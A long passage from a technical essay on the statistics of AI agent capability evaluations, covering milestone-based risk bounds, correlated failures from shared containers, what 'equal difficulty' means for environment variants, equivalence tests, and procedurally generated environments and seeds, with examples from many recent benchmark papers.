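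If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among its tries. The chance of completion then passes 1% at the eleventh try, so the evaluator can certify the target for only ten tries from the same forty failures. The gap is much wider in larger campaigns. To show a risk of at most 0.01% over a million tries with four milestones, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if the agent loses its progress and about 16 million if it keeps it.

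These limits require the agent's chance at each milestone to stay below the assumed level after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with a hidden variable that is fixed for a whole campaign. With probability *r* it makes every try succeed, and otherwise every try fails. A test of either of two milestones from a fresh campaign therefore succeeds with probability *r*, so a calculation that assumes independence puts the chance of passing both in two tries at *r*². The true chance is *r*, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. When *r* is 10%, the calculation gives 1% instead of 10%.

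A shared environment can act as this hidden variable. If all four prepared states come from one container image with too little memory to run the pipeline, the agent will fail all forty times, even if it could succeed on a larger machine. Those failures do not show that its success rate at each milestone is below 8.8% across the population, so the calculation of 169 tries has no basis. Dividing a task into milestones reduces the number of tests needed for a rare success, but evaluators still need to test the agent in additional environments.

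The calculation also assumes that the prepared states are no harder for the agent than the states it would reach in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the milestone tests do not check it. A prepared state could easily be harder, for example if an engineer completed the first half of the pipeline repair in a way the agent would never choose. The agent would then have to continue from unfamiliar code without the notes it would have made along the way.

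Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with complete attempts on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran 100 complete attempts per task and 100 tests per milestone. The measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task when success required passing every milestone in order, and on seven tasks when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the milestone method consistently underestimated the agents' success rates.

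Højmark and colleagues explain that agents can reach a correct answer without following the prescribed sequence, for instance by filling in a crossword in a different order. Their prepared states came from the agents' own earlier runs, so these results are better evidence about alternative routes than about artificial starting points. But alternative routes alone undermine the limit of 169 tries, because the calculation assumes there are none. The tasks were also highly sequential, which favored the milestone method, so underestimates may be larger on less sequential tasks.

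### A narrower claim

If an evaluator has run thirty attempts in one container and claims only that this agent succeeds less than 9.5% of the time in that container, the concerns above don't matter, because no argument about other environments can refute that claim.

Even this claim holds only for the budget tested. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report finds that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents. Agents reach the limit first on the longest tasks, and newer models gain the most from extra computation. An agent that fails thirty times with 300 turns per attempt may succeed with 3,000, so the evaluator has to state the budget along with the bound.

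The narrow claim does not justify concluding that the agent cannot repair pipelines. Kaur shows that failures under one set of conditions place no limit on the success rate under another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, the agent might succeed only in conditions that almost never occur in the test but almost always occur in use.

An evaluator can check whether the container is at fault by running a positive control. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model that has the capability, because without its success rate nobody can tell how much a failure means. For the pipeline task, the evaluator could give the container to an agent that has repaired many similar pipelines. If that agent also fails every time, the thirty failures are probably due to the container and are weak evidence about the agent under test. If it succeeds, the mirror must hold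 the packages needed for at least one repair. The control can still miss obstacles that affect only some agents. A reference agent that reads the library's source code would succeed despite the outdated documentation page, while the agent under test might have failed thirty times because it trusted that page.

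## What it means for two environments to be equally difficult

Evaluators who want to run the pipeline task in thirty environments rarely have thirty real ones, so they usually alter the original, for instance by renaming files, changing package versions or rewriting the documentation page. Each altered copy is a *variant*, an environment for the same task that differs in details meant not to matter. If the agent fails in most of the variants, the alterations may have made the task harder. An evaluator may claim that the variants are as difficult as the original, but "as difficult" can mean several things.

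### Four meanings of "same difficulty"

The *difficulty* of a task depends on how likely a given agent is to succeed at it with a given budget. An evaluator who says that a variant has the original's difficulty may be making any of four claims:

1. At least one sequence of actions solves the variant.
2. The original's solution also solves the variant.
3. A particular agent succeeds as often in the variant as in the original.
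4. The agent's average success rate over all the variants equals its success rate in the original.

A variant can be solvable even if the original's solution doesn't work in it. Suppose the variant's package mirror holds a newer version of the library that renames one function. An agent can repair the pipeline in both environments, but the script that repairs the original crashes in the variant.

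A shared solution does not guarantee equal success rates either. In the earlier example of a colleague's misleading note, renaming the file raised the agent's success rate from 10.5% to 49%, although the necessary repair stayed the same. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect. They generated customer-service tasks for a successor to τ-bench, then had a language model make them harder without changing the correct sequence of tool calls. The model made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added decoys to the databases, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wanted. Two agents had success rates 36% to 55% lower on the harder versions. When a different language model altered the tasks, success rates were only 16% to 37% lower.

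An agent can succeed equally often in the original environment and in one variant but have a different average success rate over all variants. In the pipeline example, the agent succeeds 30% of the time in both the original and a variant when both have the necessary package, but its average over all variants is 18%. The average can also match the original's success rate when no single variant does. For example, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time in half of the variants and 50% of the time in the rest averages 30%.

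### Why identical variants would add nothing

Variants are worth building only because the agent's chance of success might differ between them, so a variant need not match the original's success rate exactly. If every variant did, the correlation between attempts in the same environment (ρ) would be zero, and the evaluator would gain nothing by building variants.

Requiring variants to be as difficult as the original can badly bias the estimate of an agent's success rate. Suppose the original container lacks the package, so the agent has always failed there. The evaluator generates many variants, runs the agent ten times in each, and discards any in which it ever succeeds, assuming they are easier than the original. About 96% of the remaining variants also lack the package. If the agent is then run once in each of thirty of these and fails every time, counting each environment as one observation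 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on its success rate, although its true average across all the generated variants is 18%.

The evaluator needs a set of variants drawn fairly from the population of environments. Their average difficulty should equal the population's, and a second batch from the same source should give the same average apart from sampling error. Individual variants can differ in difficulty as much as the environments in the population do.

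The original's success rate need not equal that average, because the original is only one member of the population and often an unusual one. An evaluator may have chosen the pipeline container because the agent once succeeded in it. That container must then hold the package, so its success rate is 30%, and a fair set of variants will average 12 points less. The drop comes from how the evaluator chose the original.

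Variants that are somewhat too hard or too easy can still be better than a single environment. Thirty attempts in one randomly drawn pipeline environment typically miss the population average of 18% by about 16 points. Thirty variants with one attempt each would do worse only if their average were more than about 14 points too high or 16 points too low. Adding more variants from the same source doesn't reduce the error that comes from their being too hard or too easy on average.

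A population of environments can also be too varied for the claim. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes 200 simulated e-commerce environments that a program developed from a single design with 51 tools. The environments had 384 different tools in total, with almost no overlap between environments, and agents' performance varied substantially across them. This variety suits a claim about e-commerce systems in general, but not a claim about one task in slightly different surroundings.

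### Radicals and incidentals

Psychologists who generate test questions by computer have studied the same problem in people. Irvine called the features that change a question's difficulty *radicals* and the surface features that should not affect it *incidentals*. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of memorizing a list of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because longer numbers are harder to remember, and the particular numbers are incidentals.

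Some agent benchmarks have a similar division. In *Agentick* (2026), the difficulty level sets features such as grid size and the number of obstacles, and a random seed determines the layout. Over 37 tasks, with 25 layouts for each task and level, the average success rate of four agents fell from 54.8% at the easiest level to 17.3% at the hardest. The levels therefore work as radicals, but we can't tell from an average over layouts whether some layouts are much harder than others at the same level.

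Testing is needed to establish whether a feature is incidental. *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* (Jendryczko, Berkemeyer and Holling, 2020) describes a memory test in which people have one minute to learn which of 20 frames surrounds which of 20 symbols. The radical is how much the shapes resemble each other, and the incidentals are the pairings, their positions and the wrong answer options. All 208 participants took the same nine versions, three at each of three difficulty levels. The average score fell from about 11 out of 20 at the easiest level to about 7 at the hardest. But predicted scores for two versions at the same level also differed, by 0.74 symbols in one comparison and 1.11 in another.

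Jahn and colleagues then gave 204 new participants freshly generated versions that nobody else saw. They found averages and noise close to those in the earlier study and concluded that the incidental details have little effect. Their direct estimate of that effect is imprecise because it rests on only three versions per level. At the easiest level, differences between versions accounted for somewhere between 0.1% and 42% of the combined variation between people and between versions.

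Giving everyone the same versions makes it possible to measure how hard each one is. Giving each person new versions covers many more, but a single attempt by one person is not enough to separate a version's effect from noise. An evaluator of agents can get both advantages, because a reset clears the agent's history and lets it attempt each of many variants several times.

Test designers hope that incidentals have no effect, so that people's scores are comparable, whereas evaluators need features that are irrelevant to the claim, whether or not they affect the agent. For example, the age of the documentation page is irrelevant to the claim that an agent can repair pipelines, even though it is a radical for an agent that trusts the page and an incidental for one that reads the source code.

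A detail that doesn't affect the correct solution can still change what an agent does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate mazes. They rotated and reflected the mazes, which doesn't change the length of the shortest path, and found no significant change in performance. They then put a useless key on one of two equally short routes, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of attempts. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with only 100 pairs of attempts, that difference could be due to chance.

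### Sixteen security challenges in 24 versions each

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on security puzzles can fall while the solution stays the same. The group, mainly from Imperial College London and UK AISI, built a tool called Evolve-CTF for capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must recover a secret string from a program with a deliberate weakness. They created variants of two challenges from Cybench and 14 from a similar collection, Intercode, giving 24 versions of each, including the original.

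The tool can rename everything in a program, insert comments, or insert redundant loops, conditional statements or functions. It can also combine these insertions and pass the result through an obfuscator, which makes code hard to read. None of these changes affects what the program does, so the original way of finding the secret still works. The tool confirms this for each version by running the challenge's reference solution.

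Honarvar and colleagues tested 13 configurations of nine language models, with five attempts per version, for a total of 24,960. Each attempt had a limit of 200,000 tokens and three chances to submit the secret. The table gives the average success rate across all challenges and configurations for some of the changes.

| Change to the program | Success rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.7% to 99.3% |
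| New names | 97.3% | 95.8% to 98.9% |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% | 95.1% to 98.9% |
| Inserted conditionals | 95.1% | 93.0% to 97.2% |
| Inserted functions | 94.3% | 91.9% to 96.8% |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% | 85.4% to 91.5% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 58.9% to 69.2% |
| New names and combined insertions | 55.7% | 50.3% to 61.1% |
| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4% | 22.8% to 33.9% |

Changes that each reduced success only a little reduced it much more when combined. If the four kinds of insertion had acted independently, the success rate with all four would have been about 82%, but it was 64%. Greater length does not explain the gap, because the tool used fewer insertions of each kind in the combined version to keep the program about the same length. An evaluator who has tested several alterations one at a time therefore can't assume that a variant with all of them is equally difficult.

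The averages also combine very different challenges. Altering the code makes a challenge harder only if the agent has to understand the code. In three of the 16, the agent only has to run the program, and agents solved these almost every time in every version. Their success rate on the other 13 under heavy obfuscation was therefore about 12%.

Honarvar and colleagues do not claim that their versions are equally difficult. They contrast Evolve-CTF with Turbulence, a method that produces coding problems of similar difficulty with different solutions. Versions that share a solution can therefore have very different success rates, and problems can be similarly difficult without sharing one. The Evolve-CTF versions are also not a fair sample of ordinary programs, which rarely contain so much useless code, so they are better suited to testing how well agents cope with disguised code than to estimating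 an average over natural variants.

### Budgets, effort and ceilings

Of the failed attempts, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% after three wrong submissions, and the remaining 1% at a limit on messages. The altered programs seldom led agents to a wrong answer, but they made the work longer, so the differences in difficulty depend on the budget. Suppose an agent needs at most 80,000 tokens for an original and between 120,000 and 180,000 for a variant. With a limit of 200,000 tokens it always solves both, but with a limit of 100,000 it always solves the original and never the variant. Honarvar and colleagues accept that a larger budget might turn some failures into successes, but point out that the variants would still take more effort.

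Two environments with the same success rate can still require different amounts of work. Across all attempts, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the originals, 4,535 after renaming and 8,776 with combined insertions. Even when an agent solves every variant, an evaluator can compare the number of tool calls or tokens in its successful attempts. If a variant takes twice as much work, a smaller budget would probably produce a gap in success rates.

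High success rates on the originals hide small effects. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that four models could already solve reliably, because a challenge that no agent can solve cannot get measurably harder. Renaming lowered a success rate of 98.0% by only 0.7 points, but it reduced the ratio of successes to failures by roughly a quarter, from 49 to 1 to about 36 to 1. If renaming reduced this ratio by a quarter everywhere, an agent with a 50% success rate would fall to about 42%, and the 64.0% for combined insertions would fall to about 57%, close to the 55.7% measured when renaming and combined insertions were applied together. This check is rough, because the intervals for the original and renamed versions overlap, but it shows how a feature can look incidental just because the task is easy.

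### Testing for equal difficulty

The easiest check is to run the reference solution in every variant. If it works, the variant can be solved the same way as the original. If it fails, the variant may still be solvable another way, and the evaluator has to find a new solution before deciding whether to keep the variant. This check cannot detect a missing instruction, because the reference solution is a prepared list of commands that runs the same way whatever the instructions say.

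Keren and colleagues added a check for faulty tasks. They gave an agent the correct tool calls, but shuffled the order and removed some details, which the agent had to get from the simulated customer. On older tasks whose faults were already known, the agent solved 75% of the valid airline tasks, 83% of the valid retail tasks, and none of the eight faulty airline tasks. This is encouraging, but zero out of eight is compatible with a true solve rate of up to 31%, so some faulty tasks could still pass the check.

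To estimate success rates, an evaluator has to run *calibration agents*, which attempt the variants before the real test. *CUA-SWE* (2026) uses such trial runs to find out whether a software task is trivial, out of reach or informative. A fixed scorer determines correctness, independently of the trial agents. Keeping the trial agents' results separate from judgments about whether a variant is valid likewise prevents the selection problem described above. The evaluator can discard a variant because its scorer is broken or its instructions are incomplete, but not because an agent did unexpectedly well or badly in it.

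Calibration can keep the average difficulty of generated tasks fairly stable. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) generated English and Korean logic puzzles that models solve without tools. They adjusted each generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, allowing 10 percentage points either way. When they later generated new puzzles with the same settings, 20 of 24 groups were still within those ranges, and the other four missed by at most 7 points.

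The calibration also showed that a puzzle's structure is a poor guide to its difficulty. In seven of the 15 puzzle types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones. The order of the levels mostly held for other models too, with accuracy falling from easy to hard in 85% of the combinations of model and task. But the percentages for each level apply only to the reference model.

Finding no significant difference between two success rates does not show that they are equal, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. Arghal and colleagues' evidence that rotated mazes are equally difficult has this weakness. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends an *equivalence test*. The evaluator declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.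 This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the variant is easier by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is harder by more than that.

Equivalence tests need many attempts. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time in both the original environment and a variant, the evaluator needs about 360 attempts in each for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 points of each other. A 5-point margin requires about 1,440 attempts in each. Singh's formula gives only 260 for the 10-point margin because it accounts for only one of the two tests that must pass. With 260 attempts in each environment, the chance of passing both tests is about 60%.

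Testing every variant this way would take many attempts and is unnecessary, because only the variants' average difficulty has to match the original's. The evaluator can instead take many tasks and run one attempt at each in the original environment and one in a variant. The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two results differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, about 170 tasks are enough for a 10-point margin.

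Two averages can be equal because changes in individual results cancel out. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between language models and compressed versions that need less memory. In 145 of them, both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly. An agent can likewise succeed on different tasks in two environments, but part of that difference comes from the model's sampling, so the evaluator should compare it with the difference between two attempts in the same environment.

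The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin taken from the data only shows which differences the data rule out. In one of its comparisons, the estimated difference was about 0.08 standard deviations, but the data ruled out only differences of 0.43 or more. The paper calls this result inconclusive, but it would have looked like proof of equivalence if the margin had been set at 0.43 afterwards.

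Choi and colleagues compared matched puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points that they had set in advance. Across the 12 models, English accuracy ranged from 2.7 points below Korean accuracy to 5.0 points above it, and the two versions passed the equivalence test. A margin that wide would not help an evaluator decide between two agents whose success rates are 3 points apart.

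### When every agent scores zero

Calibration does not work when every agent fails every time, which is often when an evaluator wants to claim that agents lack a capability. Suppose the original pipeline container lacks a package that every repair needs, while a variant has the package but requires a repair too difficult for any available agent. Every agent scores zero in both, so the two environments are equally difficult for these agents. But a stronger agent might solve the variant 60% of the time and would still never solve the original.

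An equivalence test would miss the difference. If all thirty attempts in each environment fail, the upper bound on each success rate is 9.5%, so the variant passes a test with a 10-point margin. At a success rate of 30%, the test would need twelve times as many attempts. Yet the true rates could be 0.1% and 9%, a ninetyfold difference. Software that estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results would report a confidence interval of zero width, because the results are all identical.

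Choi and colleagues ran into this problem twice. They left three models out of the comparison between languages because the models' overall accuracy was below 3%. They also tried to recalibrate a Korean code-breaking puzzle with a weaker reference model, Qwen3.5-27B, but it solved none of the original puzzles at any level, so they had to add easier puzzles before they could adjust the levels to it. On versions calibrated with another model, Qwen3.5-27B solved 11% of the easy puzzles, 18% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, so even the order of difficulty was unreliable when accuracy was near zero.

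An evaluator can raise scores above zero by using a stronger agent, a larger budget, hints or an easier version of the task, but each of these changes the conditions under which difficulty is measured. A stronger agent, for example, may do equally well in variants that differ greatly in difficulty for the weaker one. People can at least rule out broken tasks by inspecting them. Keren and colleagues examined all 15 of their tasks that no agent had solved, found every one valid, and attributed the failures to the agents' mistakes. Their review showed that the tasks were solvable, but not that any two were equally difficult.

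## Procedural generation and environment seeds

Building thirty variants of the pipeline task by hand would take an engineer a long time, but a program can build them in minutes. Video games have long used such programs to make new maps, a technique called *procedural generation*. A *generator* takes an environment seed, the number from which it derives all its random choices, and a group of settings that limit those choices, such as the library versions that the package mirror may hold. It is a function:

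environment = *G*(seed, settings).

A seed reliably reproduces an environment only if the generator has no other inputs. If the generator also reads the clock or downloads the newest version of a package, the same seed may produce a different environment next month.

### From a seed to a container

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that produced 1,170 environments for training agents in seven areas of computing and mathematics. In one task, which resembles the pipeline example, an agent has to build a clean database from six months of messy retail data. The generator first draws a complete, correct set of customers, products and transactions, along with a list of defects to add later. It writes this data to files and checks that a program can recover exactly the same data from them. Then it damages the files according to the list, for instance by duplicating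 records. Hu and colleagues allow only reversible damage, so the damaged files still determine the correct answer. The generator has that answer without solving the task because it began with the correct data.

A generator for the pipeline task could follow the same order:

```
function make_environment(seed, settings):

    # Every detail gets its own random number
    draw(name, options) = a choice from options, made with hash(seed, name)

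    # 1. Draw the details
    fault    = draw("fault", settings.faults)
    version  = draw("library version", settings.versions)
    packages = draw("packages in mirror", settings.package_sets)
    page     = draw("documentation page", settings.pages)
    names    = draw("file names", settings.names)

    # 2. Make the data and derive the correct answer
    sales        = make_sales(hash(seed, "sales"), settings.rows)
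    hidden_sales = make_sales(hash(seed, "hidden sales"), settings.rows)
    answer       = correct_summary(hidden_sales)

    # 3. Build the container
    pipeline    = insert(fault, working_pipeline(version))
    environment = build(pipeline, sales, packages, page, names)

    # 4. Reject broken cases
    if pipeline turns hidden_sales into answer:
        reject "nothing to repair"
    apply reference_repair to a copy of environment
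    if the repaired pipeline does not turn hidden_sales into answer:
        reject "reference repair failed"

    return environment, hidden_sales, answer
```

The agent sees only the environment. The scorer keeps the hidden sales file and the answer.

The last check can change which environments the agent is tested on. In the earlier example, the reference repair fails in the 40% of environments that lack the necessary package. The generator rejects these environments, which raises the agent's average success rate from 18% to 30%. If the claim covers mirrors with missing packages, the evaluator has to keep these environments and use the check only to label them.

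A generator that checks environments with a single reference repair can also discard ones that an agent could solve. Suppose half of the mirrors hold only package A and half hold only package B, and either package is enough. If the reference repair uses A, the generator discards every mirror that holds only B. An agent that always uses A fails in half of the original environments, but the evaluation would include none of them. Adding a second reference repair that uses B would prevent this.

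### Repeating an environment and repeating an attempt

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can plan trips at the lowest total cost when each tool has a price. To set a tool's price in a given query, the benchmark joins a global seed, the query's identifier and the tool's name, then hashes the result with SHA-256, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. That number seeds the random draw of the price. With the same global seed (42 in the main experiment), a tool has the same price every time a query is run, but a different price in another query. Changing the global seed changes the prices in all queries.

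Including the names in the hashes lets the evaluator add a tool without changing the prices of existing ones. If the generator took all its random numbers from one sequence, adding a tool near the start would shift every later draw, and the old seed would produce a different environment. The evaluator still has to save the generator's code and settings with the seed, because a change to either can alter the environment.

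A small random draw can determine the correct answer. CostBench has tools that perform one step, priced between 15 and 25, and tools that combine several steps. The price of a combined tool is the sum of its steps' prices plus a small random amount, typically a few tenths or less. Without these random amounts, every complete route would cost the same, so they alone determine which route is cheapest. A shortest-path algorithm finds that route, and the main measure of success is whether the agent chose exactly the same tools.

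The environment seed is separate from the *sampling seed*, which controls the model's random choice of words. A harness should set and record the two separately so that evaluators can measure how each affects the results.

| Environment seed | Sampling seed | What repeated attempts measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same | New each time | The success rate in one environment |
| New each time | New each time | The average success rate over the generator's environments |
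| Same | Same | Whether the harness can reproduce an attempt |

If a harness uses one number as both the environment seed and the sampling seed, and reuses it for every attempt, thirty attempts may be nearly identical. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't hold the model's choices constant when the environment changes. A different file name or error message changes the probabilities of the model's next words, so the same random number can select a different word.

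Qian and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the model's randomness and makes the effect of the prices easier to see. But it can also change the agent's performance, as Bjarnason and colleagues found for DeepSWE-preview. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives a more extreme example from ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels are generated from seeds. In the game miner, trained networks averaged 5.93 points on new levels when they sampled actions from their own probabilities. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60 on the same levels, less than the 1.17 from random play. An evaluator who wants to isolate the environment's effect can instead leave sampling on and average several attempts per environment.

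### What automatic checks catch

Every Tev environment must pass eight automatic checks. One requires two separately written reference solvers to produce identical output files. If the files differ, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is ambiguous and reject the environment. Another check tries 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting an empty file or an answer prepared for a single seed, and all must score zero. The solvers and scorers share no code, so a bug in one does not automatically appear in the others. No language model is used once the generator is written, and producing and checking an environment takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time.

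Other systems use a language model to write each environment's code, which allows more variety but also new kinds of mistakes. *The World Won't Stay Still* calls its original online shop a "seed environment", meaning a starting design rather than a random number. Its program, ProEvolve, made 50 separate sequences of changes to this shop. Each sequence adds a capability, then adds shortcuts between existing functions, then removes some functions. The total of 200 environments counts the original shop once per sequence, so only 150 are new. Because a language model proposes and programs the changes, an evaluator cannot rely on a random seed to recreate the finished environments and has to store them.

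Automatic tests found no defects in the tools of 144 of the 150 new environments. In one of the other six, a single missing import statement broke 36 tests. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate mistakes, just as thirty failed attempts may have one cause. The pipeline removed this environment before building anything further on it.

*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn 100 themes into small text-based games. For each theme, the model wrote the rules, a level generator and a program to check them. Sixty-five games passed tests of whether they ran, could produce valid levels and gave scores that reflected skill. For the last test, a weaker and a stronger language model played the game, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the weaker one consistently did better. This test removes games with nearly random scores,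 but it can also remove valid games in which the stronger model has a particular weakness, and those are the most useful games for an evaluator looking for such weaknesses.

These checks missed some errors. Zhang and colleagues express an agent's score as a percentage of the checking program's estimate of the highest possible score. Agents occasionally exceeded 100% because the program had underestimated what a good player could do.

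### Different seeds with the same flaw

Tev also requires that at least six seeds of each generator give different results. The check compares the identity of the underlying data, a fingerprint of all the files the agent receives, and the task's identifier. It reliably detects a generator that ignores its seed. But changing one customer's name also changes the fingerprint, so environments can pass even if they share every detail that affects whether the agent succeeds. Tev's own seeds change much more, including the data values, the layout and the position of every defect.

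Suppose an evaluator's generator for the pipeline task changes the customer names, invoice dates and file names but copies the package mirror from the original container. The evaluator generates thirty environments and runs one attempt in each. If the mirror lacks the package the task needs, all thirty attempts fail, so the probability of zero successes is 0.40, the same as for thirty attempts in one container. Treating the environments as independent would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, but the evaluator has tested only one mirror.

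Measuring ρ, the correlation between attempts in the same environment, would not reveal the problem. Because the agent has the same chance of success in all thirty environments, the estimate would be close to zero. That suggests that environments hardly matter, but the estimate covers only the details that the generator varies. Before trusting it, the evaluator should list the details that could decide the outcome and check that each one differs between seeds.

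Generated environments can share most of their tools even when their reported diversity is high. For ProEvolve's e-commerce environments, the average *Jaccard distance* between sets of tools was 0.976. This distance is the share of all tools in two sets that appear in only one of them, so 0.976 means almost no overlap. But the original shop had 51 tools, and each new environment keeps everything from the previous version except what the program deliberately removes. Each sequence added about 11 tools on average. Two environments with the same 51 tools and 11 different ones each would have a distance of only about 0.3, so the published figure must describe the added tools. It is good evidence that the program produces varied additions, but an agent that misuses one of the original tools could fail in nearly all of the environments.

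### The generator as a shared cause

Even a generator that varies all the right details can put one mistake into every environment. If its instruction template names the wrong output folder, agents will save the repaired pipeline in a folder the scorer doesn't check, and every attempt will count as a failure. The reference repair will still pass because it doesn't depend on the instructions.

The earlier calculation for environments also applies to generators. Let *p*_G be an agent's average success rate over all the environments that generator *G* can make. If the evaluator uses *J* generators, *K* environments from each and *m* attempts per environment, the variance of the overall success rate is

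Var(*p*_G)/*J* + *V*_E/(*JK*) + *V*_A/(*JKm*).

Var(*p*_G) measures differences between generators, *V*_E is the average variance between environments from the same generator, and *V*_A is the average variance between attempts in the same environment. With a single generator, new seeds reduce the second and third terms but not the first.

In the pipeline example, suppose each separately written generator has a 10% chance of containing the wrong folder name, and the agent succeeds 18% of the time on average when the name is correct. The table shows the probability that all thirty attempts fail when each attempt uses a new environment.

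| Generators | Environments from each | Probability of thirty failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.005 |

The probability is twenty times as high with one generator as with thirty, although the correlation between attempts from the same generator is only about 0.02. That correlation would hardly affect the standard error of a success rate, but it matters a great deal for a record of zero successes.

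A second generator removes most of the excess and makes the mistake easier to find. If the agent succeeds in 3 of 15 environments from one generator and in none from the other, the evaluator has reason to inspect the second generator's instructions. The benefit depends on writing the two separately, because two programmers who copy the same template, or one language model that writes both, may repeat the same mistake. Tev's rules require at least two generators in each of its seven areas, and a similarity check rejects near-copies, but coding agents wrote all the generators and people then reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, for all 100 themes.

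### Settings that change the difficulty

Changing a generator's settings can unintentionally change the difficulty. Whether this matters depends on which of the earlier meanings of equal difficulty the evaluator needs. Tev's settings include the size of the data. From the smallest size to the largest, the median number of input files grows from 17 to 28 and their total size from 51 to 586 kilobytes, while the steps of the work stay the same. Hu and colleagues define difficulty as a particular agent's success rate, not as size. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved none of the 52 environments they tried at the two larger sizes.

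A setting called "hard" can be easier for some models. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates conversations in which a model must revise its conclusions as new facts arrive. For example, the model might read that a category of objects normally has some property, and then that one object is an exception. Invented words such as "Kitylu" stand for the objects, so the model cannot rely on memorized facts. The harder setting has longer chains of rules and more irrelevant information. On one type of question, it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 50.8% to 31.4%, but the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-4-E4B rose from 53.7% to 60.6%.

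The changes that ProEvolve made to its online shop also affected agents differently. GPT-5 completed 56% of task steps in the original shop, 65% after the program added a capability, 77% after it added shortcuts and 45% after it removed functions. Qwen3-235B rose from 59% to 63% with the new capability but fell to 46% with the shortcuts. The program also wrote new tasks for each version, so these differences reflect the tasks as well as the environments. Running the same tasks in two versions that both support them would isolate the environment's effect.

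AutoEnv's games are a clearer warning because Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment to explain an unexpected result. In eight of the 36 games they selected, ordinary words have reversed meanings, so that poison restores health, for example, and water reduces it. They expected these games to be harder, but seven language models averaged 40.7% in the reversed games and 34.9% in the others.

Zhang and colleagues then took games with ordinary meanings and reversed the wording without changing the rules. Scores fell by 68.8%. Reversed meanings therefore make a game harder, and something else must have made the eight reversed games easier. Zhang and colleagues think the generation process probably made them simpler. This fits the reversed games' averages of 414 lines of code and 5.75 possible actions, compared with 469 lines and 6.14 actions for the others. However, the differences are small,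 and with only eight games, one or two easy ones could raise the average score.

Six of the seven models scored higher in the reversed games, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. All seven models played the same eight games, so an unusually easy game would have raised all their scores. Generating more reversed games would be a better test than adding more models. To study one feature of an environment, an evaluator can also copy Zhang and colleagues' experiment by changing only that feature and keeping the seed and all other details fixed.

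### How much a result depends on the seeds

Even with a well-built environment generator, different seeds give different evaluation results. Suppose two evaluators each draw thirty environments for the pipeline task and run an agent with an 18% success rate once in each environment. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so one evaluator could easily report 10% and the other 23%.

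Keshari found that this kind of variation can affect a published comparison. The study tested each trained network on three random draws of levels, with 128 plays per draw. In its case study, which compared two network designs, one conclusion depended on the seed used to draw the levels and on the choice of statistical test. Keshari averages the three results for each network rather than counting them as three independent tests, because they come from the same network. If an evaluator tried three independent draws and reported the most favorable one, the chance of a false finding at the 5% level would rise to about 14%. Choosing the seeds before seeing any results prevents this.

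Qian and colleagues reran two of their models with global seeds of 1000, 2000 and 3000, and the results, each averaged over up to 381 queries, differed by no more than 5%. Qwen3-14B chose the cheapest route on about a third of the queries. At that rate, its three averages would typically span about 4 percentage points even if every new seed completely reshuffled which queries it got right. The reruns therefore show that the benchmark's average is stable, but they don't rule out large effects of the prices on individual queries. Measuring those effects would require comparing the results for each query when the prices change and when they stay the same.

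Sadhu and colleagues made a separate set of 1,200 conversations to test whether their results are stable. Each of its 20 seeds has 30 conversations of each of two kinds. Twenty seeds measure variation between draws better than three. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 25 points, averages over 30 conversations will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points by chance alone, and 20 averages are enough to see whether the actual spread is much larger. But one program determines the correct answers for all 20 seeds, so if it applied a rule of reasoning wrongly, the scores could be stable but wrong for every seed.

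Fresh seeds also help detect memorization. In the ProcGen game heist, networks that trained longer averaged 6.94 points on the 200 levels they had practiced, compared with 3.54 for random play, but their scores on new levels did not improve. Developers could likewise train a language model on environments from published seeds, so an evaluator should keep some seeds private until the test.

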